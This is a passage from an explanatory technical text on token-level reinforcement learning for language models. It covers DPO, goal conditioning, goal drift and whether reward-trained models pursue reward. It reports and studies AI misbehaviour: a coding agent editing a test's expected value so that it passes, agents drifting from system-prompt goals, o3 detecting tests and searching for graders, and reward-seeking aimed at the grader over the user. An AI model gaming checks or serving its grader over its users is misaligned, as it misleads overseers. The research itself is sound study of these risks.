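The soft Bellman equation can also be solved for the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

Since V follows from Q, the soft Q-function determines the reward. The reward also determines Q, through the backward calculation. Rafailov and colleagues use this to prove that rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one in the token-level MDP, for a fixed β and reference policy. Earlier proofs for other MDPs needed a discount below 1. This one doesn't, because the texts form a tree, so a text never returns to an earlier state.

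A policy contains less information than a Q-function, because softmax gives the same probabilities if one adds a constant to every logit in a state. What one can recover from the probabilities is the log-ratio:

β log(π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

This is the advantage of the token. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) proves a similar result, that optimal logits and Q-values agree only in their deviations from their averages. For β = 0.5, the log-ratios in the example are:

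| Text | First token | Second token | Sum | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.055 | 0.283 | 0.338 | 1 |
| ab | 0.055 | −0.717 | −0.662 | 0 |
| ba | −0.062 | 0 | −0.062 | 0.6 |
| bb | −0.062 | 0 | −0.062 | 0.6 |

Every sum is lower than the original reward by 0.662, the soft value of the empty response, so the differences between texts are exactly right. The reward is now divided among the tokens differently than in the original, where all of it came at the end. Its scale is unknown unless one knows β, because doubling both β and all the rewards gives the same policy.

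### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on people's choices between pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It assumes that the probability of choosing response w over response l depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(w preferred to l) = σ(R(w) − R(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

When one adds up the log-ratios along a response, each intermediate value V appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the value of the prompt x remains:

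R(y) = V(x) + β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

Both responses answer the same prompt, so V(x) cancels in the difference. Replacing π* with the model in training gives the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log(π(w | x)/π_ref(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x)/π_ref(l | x)) )

In the example, the reward for aa is 0.4 higher than for ba, so people choose aa over ba 60% of the time (σ(0.4)). Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the model predicts 50%. With enough comparisons among the four texts, the model would reach the probabilities in the row for β = 0.5.

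The original 2023 derivation treated each response as one action. The token-level derivation leads to the same loss, but it also predicts that each token's log-ratio is its advantage. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a model with 2.8 billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts. In a summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management position. The log-ratios singled out the altered words, although the training data contained only people's comparisons of whole summaries. The evidence consists of a few examples.

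The derivation also explains why DPO often makes the preferred responses less probable, which had puzzled developers. On text from the reference policy, the average log-ratio, scaled by β, is −β·KL(π_ref ‖ π), so it can't be positive. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, so the average probability of such responses then has to fall, even as the model learns to rank them above the rejected ones.

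If the log-ratios add up to a reward, searching for the most probable text amounts to searching for a high reward. Rafailov and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at each step. On 256 new posts, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-chosen ones 10 to 15% more often when the search used five beams. Adding more beams made the summaries much longer and worse, which the researchers take as a sign of over-optimising an imperfect reward.

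### Every model is optimal for some reward

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. There is a short proof. Take any policy π₀ and define the reward as

r(s, a) = β log(π₀(a | s)/π_ref(a | s))

The objective J(π) then equals minus β times the KL divergence between π and π₀ over whole texts. Its maximum is at π = π₀, so π₀ is optimal.

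The proof does not depend on how π₀ was produced. A network with random weights is optimal for the reward constructed from it, and so is a model trained to give wrong answers. Changing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 also changes the reward for which the model is optimal, although the network is the same.

The result therefore doesn't show that a model estimates future reward. A table of the probabilities in the two-token example is an optimal soft Q-function, but it doesn't calculate an expected reward. The result also doesn't show that a model has a goal. If we construct the reward from the model's probabilities and then find that the model maximises it, we have learned only what the model tends to write.

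An older version of this point concerns utility functions. If utility can depend on a whole history, any behaviour maximises some utility, because one can assign 1 to the history that happened and 0 to all others. Even an agent that loses money in a circle of trades is optimal by that standard. One reply is that the utility function should be simple. "Win the game" is a short description of a chess program's goal, and it helps predict the program's moves in positions nobody has seen it play. A reward built from log-ratios is as complicated as the model itself, and computing it for a new text requires running the model.

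The token-level MDP makes the problem worse because its states are whole histories. In the example of the firm, Broken was the same state on every visit. A firm that always repairs a broken program once, then releases it if that repair fails, acts differently on different visits to that state. No reward for states and actions makes this the only optimal behaviour, so the claim that the firm is optimal for some reward could be false. In the tree of texts, each state occurs only once, so the same claim is true of any behaviour. Safety arguments about optimal policies therefore need some further reason to apply to a language model.

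### Is frequent text good text?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a stronger claim about pretrained models. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour of an expert. One form of it looks for the Q-function whose softmax gives the recorded behaviour the highest probability. For text, this is the same problem as next-token prediction, so a pretrained model's logits already solve it. From the logits they calculate the reward of a whole response y to a prompt x:

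R(y) = α log π(y | x) + V(x)

Here α is the temperature, and V(x) is the same for all responses to the prompt, so the more probable response has the higher reward. If a model gives a popular misconception a probability of 0.3 and the correct answer 0.1, the misconception gets the higher reward.

Li and colleagues prove that comparisons based on this reward are close to the true ones, provided the model is close to the expert and the expert's policy is optimal under the true reward plus a bonus for randomness. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also lists near-optimal training data among the assumptions. The result depends heavily on this assumption, and people who write on the web often make mistakes. Li and colleagues add that even knowing the expert's policy completely would not reveal the true reward, because many rewards lead to the same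 policy.

Other papers leave the assumption implicit. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025) notes that the optimal policy is a softmax of Q and a language model is a softmax of its logits, and treats the logits as an approximation of the optimal Q-function. But any set of positive probabilities is a softmax of some set of numbers, including a weather forecast's 70% for rain and 30% for dry weather. *LC-ERD* (2026) concludes that pretraining constructs a reward for the logical consistency of the data, but the same derivation would work for a collection of contradictory texts.

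Rewards for single tokens are less certain still. If a network added 10 to every logit in one state, its probabilities and pretraining loss would stay the same. But the calculated reward of the token leading to that state would fall by 10, and the reward of each possible next token would rise by 10.

Li and colleagues also report that in experiments their reward beat language models prompted to act as judges, and sometimes beat reward models trained on human preferences. This is evidence that probability can be a useful guide to quality. They count as a special case the common method of adding the question "Is the answer correct?" after a response and using the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This can work well if the model has learned when "Yes" is the right answer. The theorem doesn't establish whether a model has learned this, so it has to be tested.

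### Values that can be wrong

We can test the claim that logits are Q-values if we fix the reward before looking at the model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that is 0 until the model reaches the correct solution and 1 for every token of the budget after that. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a model that reaches the solution at token 400 earns about 600, so a predicted value of 300 would be wrong whatever the model's logits are.

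Setlur and colleagues compare imitating correct solutions with learning from such rewards. For a budget of H tokens and n training examples, the shortfall of imitation can grow as H/√n, while a simple method that uses rewards has a shortfall of about H/n. If H and n are both 10,000, the shortfalls are 100 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result requires that the original model's correct solutions vary in length and that the model has a fair chance of doing better than its own average. Experiments with models of 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters supported the prediction. The large benefit from adding a reward suggests that imitation does not already produce the optimal Q-function for solving problems quickly.

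One can also train the logits to match values for a chosen reward. *ShiQ* (2025) does this by turning the soft Bellman equation into a training loss. *Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) estimates how promising each step of a solution is by searching through many continuations that lead to right or wrong answers, then trains the model so that each step's log-ratio matches the change in this value. After three rounds with 10,000 problems each, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 80.6% on GSM8K, from 22.5% to 26.5% on MATH, a harder set, and from 23.5% to 27.9% on AGIEval-Math, which was not used in training. These gains show that the values were useful training targets, but the trained log-ratios may still be inaccurate as values on new problems.

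A direct test compares predictions with results on prompts or responses that the model hasn't seen. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) trains a predictor that uses only the prompt to estimate the average reward a given model's responses will receive. That average is the value of the starting state, and one can check the prediction by sampling responses and scoring them. Software can also use such predictions to choose a suitable model for each prompt.

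The evidence for the log-ratios themselves is mixed. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used log-ratios from a DPO-trained model to score unfinished responses, then dropped the weak ones and continued each of the others in several ways. The baseline was best-of-N sampling, which writes N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With equal computation, TreeBoN won 65% of comparisons on a tutoring benchmark and around 60% on several others. With 6.3% of the computation, it still won 55%. Ordinary reward models were poor at scoring unfinished responses, because their scores for the first third of a response were only weakly related to their scores for the whole. The log-ratios therefore contain some information about future reward. But the theory uses their plain sum, and TreeBoN got its best results with a weighted one.

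In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a case where the log-ratios fail on paraphrased responses. They trained models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. One version used the log-ratio as the reward. The other added a small layer that computes a reward from the network's internal representation of the response. Both versions started from the same networks and used the same training data and loss. Both ranked all the original responses correctly, including on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the version with the extra layer was still right every time, while the log-ratios were right about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

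The log-ratios did so badly because all possible wordings share a fixed total probability. If training makes "Yes" more probable, less is left for "Sure", even though both express agreement. They are separate states in the tree of texts, and the one-to-one link between rewards and Q-functions doesn't require similar texts to have similar values. The failure was less extreme on ordinary chat data, where the extra layer usually did better on paraphrased and translated responses, but the log-ratios did as well or better on mathematics and code.

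In another experiment, the log-ratios of a one-billion-parameter model identified correct answers that the model couldn't write. They correctly judged whether a route through a network of points visits each point exactly once and returns to the start in 99.3% of new cases, but the model didn't produce a single correct route. The penalty explains how this is possible. For example, if the reference policy writes the correct answer with a probability of one in a billion, that answer has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and β is 0.1, the optimal policy raises the probability by a factor of about 22,000. The model then has a perfect soft Q-function for correctness but still answers correctly only about once in 45,000 attempts.

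### When tools add luck

DPO relies on the intermediate values cancelling, and this requires the next state to depend only on the model's action. With tools it may also depend on chance, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out. The soft Q-function is then an average over the tool's possible outputs:

Q(s, a) = E[V(s′)]

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, add up the log-ratios for this case. With one turn as one action and a reward R at the end, the result is

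R = V(s₁) + Σ β log(π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) + Σ (V(s′) − E[V(s′)])

The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse the tool's outputs were than expected. It doesn't cancel when one compares two runs.

For example, an agent searches for a price and finds it half the time. If it does, it reports the price and earns 1. If it doesn't, it can admit this, which earns 0.2, or guess, which earns 0. The reference policy does each half the time, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy admits the failure with a probability of 0.60, and the rewards break down as follows:

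| Search result | Reply | Reward | Value at the start | Log-ratio of the reply | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price found | Reports it | 1 | 0.555 | 0 | 0.445 |
| Nothing found | Admits it | 0.2 | 0.555 | 0.090 | −0.445 |
| Nothing found | Guesses | 0 | 0.555 | −0.110 | −0.445 |

Suppose people compare a run that found the price with one that admitted failure. They prefer the first σ(0.8), or 69%, of the time, but the optimal policy's log-ratios predict only 48%. DPO would therefore move the model away from the optimal policy. If all comparisons were of this kind, the model would fit them best by admitting failure with probability 0.10 and guessing with probability 0.90. Comparing two replies to the same search result avoids the problem, because neither reply then benefits from a luckier search.

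Rafailov and colleagues suggested that DPO on complete runs could teach agents to explore optimally. Xiong and colleagues' result limits this to tools whose outputs follow from the history. They tested such a case, in which models solved mathematics problems by writing programs and the code fully determined the outputs. Their version of DPO leaves the observation tokens out of the loss. Along with a similar method, it raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Gemma model by 6.4 percentage points on GSM8K, to 83.9%, and by 5.1 points on MATH, to 51.2%. For conversations with people, whose replies vary, Xiong and colleagues recommend training a separate value network to estimate the effect of chance and correct for it.

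The proof that every model is optimal for some reward still holds when tools return random outputs, because the reward β log(π₀/π_ref) makes π₀ optimal whatever the tools return. But one can no longer use log-ratios to calculate the difference in reward between two runs. One could still calculate the reward from a full Q-function, but only by averaging V over the tool's possible outputs, and the model's logits for its own tokens don't include the probabilities of those outputs.

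*RTPO* (2026) estimates values for whole turns separately from the logits and averages over the environment's possible replies. It also uses the fact that a tool receives the model's call but not its reasoning. Two transcripts with the same calls and replies but different reasoning therefore have the same optimal value from the next turn on, although they are different states in the token-level MDP.

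## Goal: an instruction in the text, or a result to condition on

The word "goal" has at least four meanings when people apply it to a language model, and each has a different place in the coding-agent example:

| Meaning of "goal" | In the coding-agent example | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the context | "Make it pass" in line 1 | In the text the model reads |
| The reward used in training | A number that a grader computes after line 9 | Outside the transcript |
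| A result to condition on | A heading such as "All tests pass by the end of this session", if a developer puts one above line 1 | In the text the model reads |
| An aim that the model itself represents | Whatever steers the network towards a passing test, or towards a correct price, if anything does | In the network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) |

If the agent changes the test's expected value from 90 to 100, it follows line 1 literally, makes the heading true and earns full reward from a grader that only runs the test. These outcomes don't show which aim, if any, the network represents.

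### A policy that takes a goal as input

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy receives a goal g along with the state, and the reward depends on g too:

π(a | s, g) and R(s, a, g)

In a grid of squares, for example, g might be one square, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. A single network can learn to reach every square, and the user picks one at run time. The program passes g to the network separately at every step, so nothing that happens in the grid can change it. The program can check whether the agent has arrived by testing whether s = g, and some training methods depend on this comparison. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes one, hindsight experience replay, which relabels each recorded attempt as if the place where it ended had been the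 goal.

Papers on language agents often keep the goal g as a separate input to the policy, as *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* does with its plain-language goals. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write the agent's history as (g, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), which makes the goal the first item in the text. This is closer to how the software works, because the network has no separate input for g. The policy π(a | s, g) is therefore π(a | s), with the goal included in s.

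The instruction therefore has no protected place in the text and competes with everything that comes later, including emails and web pages that contain their own requests. Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt, which holds the opening instructions from whoever runs the service, over a user's messages. This ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, is learned behavior, so it can fail.

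If the harness replaces old text with a summary, the summary's wording becomes the goal. Suppose the user wrote "Make it pass, but leave the test alone" and the summary reads "Task: make the test pass". The agent could then edit the test, and it can't discover from the remaining text that the user ruled this out. Copying the user's words into every shortened context avoids the problem.

There is also no equivalent of the test s = g. "1 passed" is a good check of the literal request in line 1, but not of whether customers pay the right price. The agent has to judge its own progress, and asking it to do so explicitly can lower its success rate. When Ma and colleagues had agents estimate their progress before each action on WebShop, the simulated online shop, the success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one run, the agent treated a colour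 as already selected when it was only listed as an option, and estimated its progress at 80%.

Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3% when the prompt included earlier runs with progress estimates the same model had made after seeing how each run ended. But some of this gain came from the runs themselves, because success was still 57.8% and 45.3% when random percentages replaced the estimates.

### Goal drift

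An agent that gradually stops following its original instruction shows goal drift. The instruction is usually still in the context, word for word, but it has less influence on the next action.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made an early measurement of goal drift with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. The agent then received news articles and emails that contained arguments for the other goal but no instruction to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in a run without this pressure, minus the share in a run with it.

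After 30 simulated quarters, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. The stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit. A more emphatic prompt that called profit the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which suggests that tendencies from training interfered with the instruction.

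Drift was harder to prevent when the agent had to switch goals. In another setting, its instructions were to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and low emissions after that. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a misaligned purchase in 240 runs, some of which began with over 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking. Models were more likely to keep misaligned stocks than to buy new ones that were misaligned.

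To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length, and drift mostly fell well below its earlier level. When they replaced only the agent's side of the exchange with random strings, drift increased with the number of these replies. This suggests that the agents were copying a pattern in the context, much as in the self-conditioning experiments, and that distance from the instruction mattered less, but most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

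*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models from 2025. Under pressure alone, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. But many drifted when they took over a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. The table shows this result and those of two other tests. In one, the researchers rewrote the system prompt after the agent had spent 15 quarters on the opposite goal. In the other, a user message directly contradicted the system prompt.

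| Model | Returned to the goal after GPT-4o mini's drift | Adopted the rewritten system prompt | Followed the system prompt over the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Not reliably | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not reliably | No | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Not reliably | Mostly | More often than without reasoning |
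| Qwen3-235B | No | No | Mostly |

The rewritten prompt is the clearest contrast with π(a | s, g), where a new g would take effect directly. The goal at the top of the context had changed, but the record of their own trades influenced two models more. How well a model followed the instruction hierarchy also didn't predict how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B was among the best at following the hierarchy but among the worst at resisting drift.

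Some apparent drift may only be a different reading of the instruction. In a longer test that included a change of goal, many models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. GPT-5-mini followed the profit goal perfectly only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. The setting also matters, since nearly all the models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift in a simulated emergency room where the agent had to put insured patients first.

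### Measuring goal-directedness

An agent may also keep to its instruction but make little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities for the goal it was given:

GD = (E[R_agent] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_capable] − E[R_random])

R_agent is the agent's return, R_random is the return of random choices, and R_capable is the best return possible with the agent's own capabilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two of five blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the agent's measuring skill would give 17.4 cm, and the agent's towers average 16.8 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15), or 0.75. A clumsy agent that does its best still scores 1, because R_capable is based on its own capabilities.

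To estimate R_capable for this task, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model just to estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements, which it could repeat as often as it liked. They recorded its errors and simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size. Most models scored below 1, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

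These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a model lacks direction. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to finish quickly and answer briefly, which conflicts with careful measurement. The score covers only the goal in the prompt and requires a task with a numerical return.

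In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square on a fully visible grid, and also looked inside the network. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

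A small network, called a probe, could estimate the goal's location from the model's activations. Its best guess was less than two steps off on average, even on 15 by 15 grids. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered, so many errors may come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

This is weak evidence that the model has an aim of its own, because the prompt states where the goal is and the probe may only be recovering what the model has read. The evidence would be stronger if changing the represented goal redirected the agent. In preliminary tests, changing a single layer of the network did not redirect it. Changing all layers at once did, but only at the tokens of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the network computed about the grid is close to giving it a different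 grid.

### Conditioning on a good result

An instruction is a request for a result. Outcome-conditioning gives a predictive model the result as if it were going to happen, uses the model to predict the actions that would accompany it, and carries them out. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) popularised the idea. Its model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on recorded episodes. Each step of an episode consists of the return still to come, the state and the action, and the network learns to predict the action. To use it as an agent, one enters a high target return, carries out the predicted action, reduces the target by the reward received, and repeats. The method needs neither a value function nor a policy gradient.

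With unlimited data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues show, the network would learn the policy

π(a | s, g) = π_data(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where π_data is the policy that produced the recordings and g is now a return. The denominator is the same for every action. The policy therefore takes each action as often as it occurs in the data, multiplied by how often it led to exactly g.

Suppose a safe action always pays 0.6, and a gamble pays 1 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The data contain both equally often. If the target is 1, then

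P(gamble | return = 1) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The agent always gambles and earns 0.1 on average, although the data averaged 0.35. More data can't help, because the formula is already for unlimited data. A target of 0.6 would select the safe action, but choosing that target requires knowing that 0.6 is the best average available, which a value function would provide.

In other cases, no target makes the agent always choose the best action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which the only returns are 0 and 1. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, and a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the rest. Successes from each action then make up 9% of all episodes, so an agent with a target of 1 chooses each action half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, which is better than the 18% in the data but far below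 the 90% it would achieve by always choosing the good action.

### Choosing the goal is an action

Ortega and colleagues explain the failure as self-delusion, like the false certainty about the prize in the game with the boxes. Here, the hidden fact is whether the gamble would win. In the recordings, a return of 1 is good evidence that it did. But when a user types in a 1, the user has chosen that number, so it is no evidence about the gamble. A model that treats it as a recorded return predicts that the gamble is certain to win, when the chance is still one in ten.

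Treating the model's choice as an intervention solved the problem in the boxes example, but it doesn't produce a useful policy here. If the typed 1 counts as an intervention, it isn't evidence about the action either, so the model chooses each action as often as it appears in the data and earns 0.35. A useful policy has to compare what would follow if the agent took each action, as a Q-function does.

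### Fixed scores and random tools

The problem doesn't arise in plain text generation with a grader that always gives the same text the same score. Suppose correct answers score 1 and all others 0. If p is the total probability that the original model answers prompt x correctly, conditioning on a score of 1 gives

P(y | x, score = 1) = π_data(y | x) / p

for every correct response y, and 0 for every other. A text that scored 1 once will always score 1, so there is no luck to mistake for skill. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a more general bound. Under their assumptions, the average return falls short of the target by at most

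ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Here ε is the largest chance at any step that the environment departs from its usual response, α is the share of recorded episodes that reach the target, and H is the number of steps. With fixed scores, ε and the shortfall are both zero. In the gambling example, ε is 0.1, α is 0.05 and H is 1, so the bound is 2.2, which is more than the agent could lose.

Even with fixed scores, the target score has to occur in the data. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with their length, because the method learns from the returns of whole episodes and can't generally combine the good parts of several mediocre ones. Human graders also make the scores depend partly on luck again, since a text may get a top score because one reader was generous.

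The full problem returns when tool outputs are random. Suppose the coding agent needs the current discount rate. It can use an old copy on disk, which always leads to a score of 0.6. Or it can ask a server that replies one time in ten, and the score is 1 if the server replies and 0 if it doesn't. These are the same odds as in the gamble, so an agent with a target of 1 always asks the server. When no reply comes, a score of 1 is no longer possible. The data contain no run with this history and a final score of 1, so they don't determine what the model writes next.

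### Remedies

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove in *You Can't Count on Luck* that an outcome-conditioned agent can reliably reach exactly those targets that carry no information about how the environment will respond to its actions. A return of 1 does not qualify, because knowing it raises the predicted chance that a gamble will win from 0.1 to 1. Knowing only that the agent gambled leaves the chance at 0.1.

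Their method, ESPER, sorts recorded episodes into groups. It trains the network that assigns the groups against a second network, which tries to predict the environment's responses from them, until the groups no longer help with the prediction. It then replaces each episode's return with the average for its group, so a winning gamble counts as 0.1. The table compares ESPER with ordinary return-conditioning and with CQL, a method that learns values. The best possible average is 1 in each task:

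| Task | Return-conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gambling task with three actions | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, leaves the environment's luck in the data and changes the definition of success. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the training program labels each episode a success with a probability equal to its return, then trains the model to imitate the successes. In the example, 60% of the safe episodes and 10% of the gambles become successes, because a gamble that pays 1 always gets the label and one that pays 0 never does. The model then chooses the safe action with a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1):

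| Policy | Chance of the safe action | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| The original data | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Conditioned on a return of 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Conditioned on ESPER's group average of 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Trained on random success labels, one round | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Trained on random success labels, two rounds | 0.97 | 0.59 |

Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, even when the environment is random. This is compatible with the result of Paster and colleagues because the two results concern different targets. Lucky successes do little harm if each action counts in proportion to how often it succeeds. A target of exactly 1 does harm because the reliable outcome of 0.6 then counts as a failure.

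The weakness of Russo's method is that it can improve slowly. For a single decision, the relative improvement from one round equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their mean. Here that is (0.25/0.35)², or 51%, which raises the average success rate from 0.35 to 0.53. But if two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round raises the average only from 50% to 50.005%.

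Filtered fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers is the same procedure. When answers aren't simply right or wrong, many developers keep only responses that score above some threshold. This can speed up learning when a high score mostly reflects good choices, but too high a threshold favours actions with erratic results. A developer who kept only the coding agent's runs with a score above 0.6 would train it to rely on the server that rarely replies. Ordinary reinforcement learning on all the runs would also count the failed requests, so asking the server would have an average advantage of −0.25 and using the copy on disk would have +0.25.

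## Does a model trained on reward pursue reward?

Training uses the coding agent's score to update the model's weights, but the model usually doesn't receive the score as input. Much safety theory nevertheless assumes an agent that chooses its actions to maximize reward. That assumption treats a number the grader computes as a goal the model represents.

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent optimises. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay that discusses the argument, points out that training an agent is a separate process from the agent choosing its actions. Once training stops, the agent continues to choose actions but no longer learns. In an agent that keeps learning while it works, as people do, both processes happen at once.

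### Turner's argument

The argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO, and it has five premises. The first is that reward determines how far the weights move and in which direction, because the reward R multiplies ∇ log π in the gradient formula. The formula does not require the network to predict or represent R.

The second premise is that an update mainly strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Suppose one network writes the edit to `cart.py` by computing what customers should pay, and another writes the same edit by predicting what the grader will check. Both get a reward of 1, but the update strengthens a different computation in each. So an update strengthens reasoning about reward only if that reasoning helped produce the action.

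The third is about timing. At the start of training, an agent knows nothing about reward, so training has no reasoning about reward to strengthen. By the time the agent understands how its training works, it already has other aims. In Turner's example, someone presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. If the robot later discovers the button, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

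The fourth premise addresses the objection that training selects for agents that get high reward. Those agents need not pursue reward, because training selects equally for agents that pursue anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a grid is always the only red square, agents that seek the goal, red squares or reward all score the same. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproduction, but most people don't treat it as their chief aim.

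Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to a reward-maximising policy, but the proofs assume that the agent explores everything it could do. They don't apply to a language model, which can write far more texts than any training run could explore.

Turner concludes that agents trained with policy gradients generally won't become reward optimisers, meaning agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. By contrast, an agent that estimates Q-values for reward and takes the action with the highest estimate does choose its actions by predicted reward. PPO also estimates values, but its critic only helps compute the updates and doesn't choose the model's tokens.

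### Why language models are a harder case

The premise about timing does not hold for language models. Pretraining text includes descriptions of reinforcement learning, test suites and exam marking, so a model can think about its grader in the first run of reinforcement learning. If thinking about the grader helps the model earn reward, the update strengthens that thinking. Turner has since accepted this point, and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022.

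Models do think about their graders. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined checkpoints, or saved copies, of the reasoning model o3 from a stage that trained only capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment tasks. Reasoning about scoring and oversight also became more common on engineering tasks, and in one test it increased while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched more often for a grader among the files it could reach.

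A model that reasons about a grader doesn't necessarily do what the grader rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw very little successful reward hacking in the training tasks over this period. In a test where the model could falsify its answers to a safety board, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it began.

The other main objection, made by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, is that tracking the grader is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward function. Working out what the grader checks helps with nearly every task, whereas knowing how to apply a discount helps only with shopping carts.

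But working out what the user wants is almost as general, so breadth alone doesn't favour aiming at the grader's criteria. Suppose the user's wishes and the grader's criteria coincide in 95% of tasks, and GRPO compares one response aimed at each. In those tasks both responses score 1, so both have an advantage of 0. In the other 5%, the response aimed at the grader's criteria scores 1 and the other scores 0, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. If the two strategies are otherwise equally good, training favours aiming at the grader's criteria, entirely because of that 5%. Turner's premise about selection is therefore correct when reward and intention coincide in every task, but real graders make mistakes, so the two sometimes differ.

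### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that scores well through habit isn't reward-seeking under this definition. Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking, because a model that serves the grader behaves the same as one that serves the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

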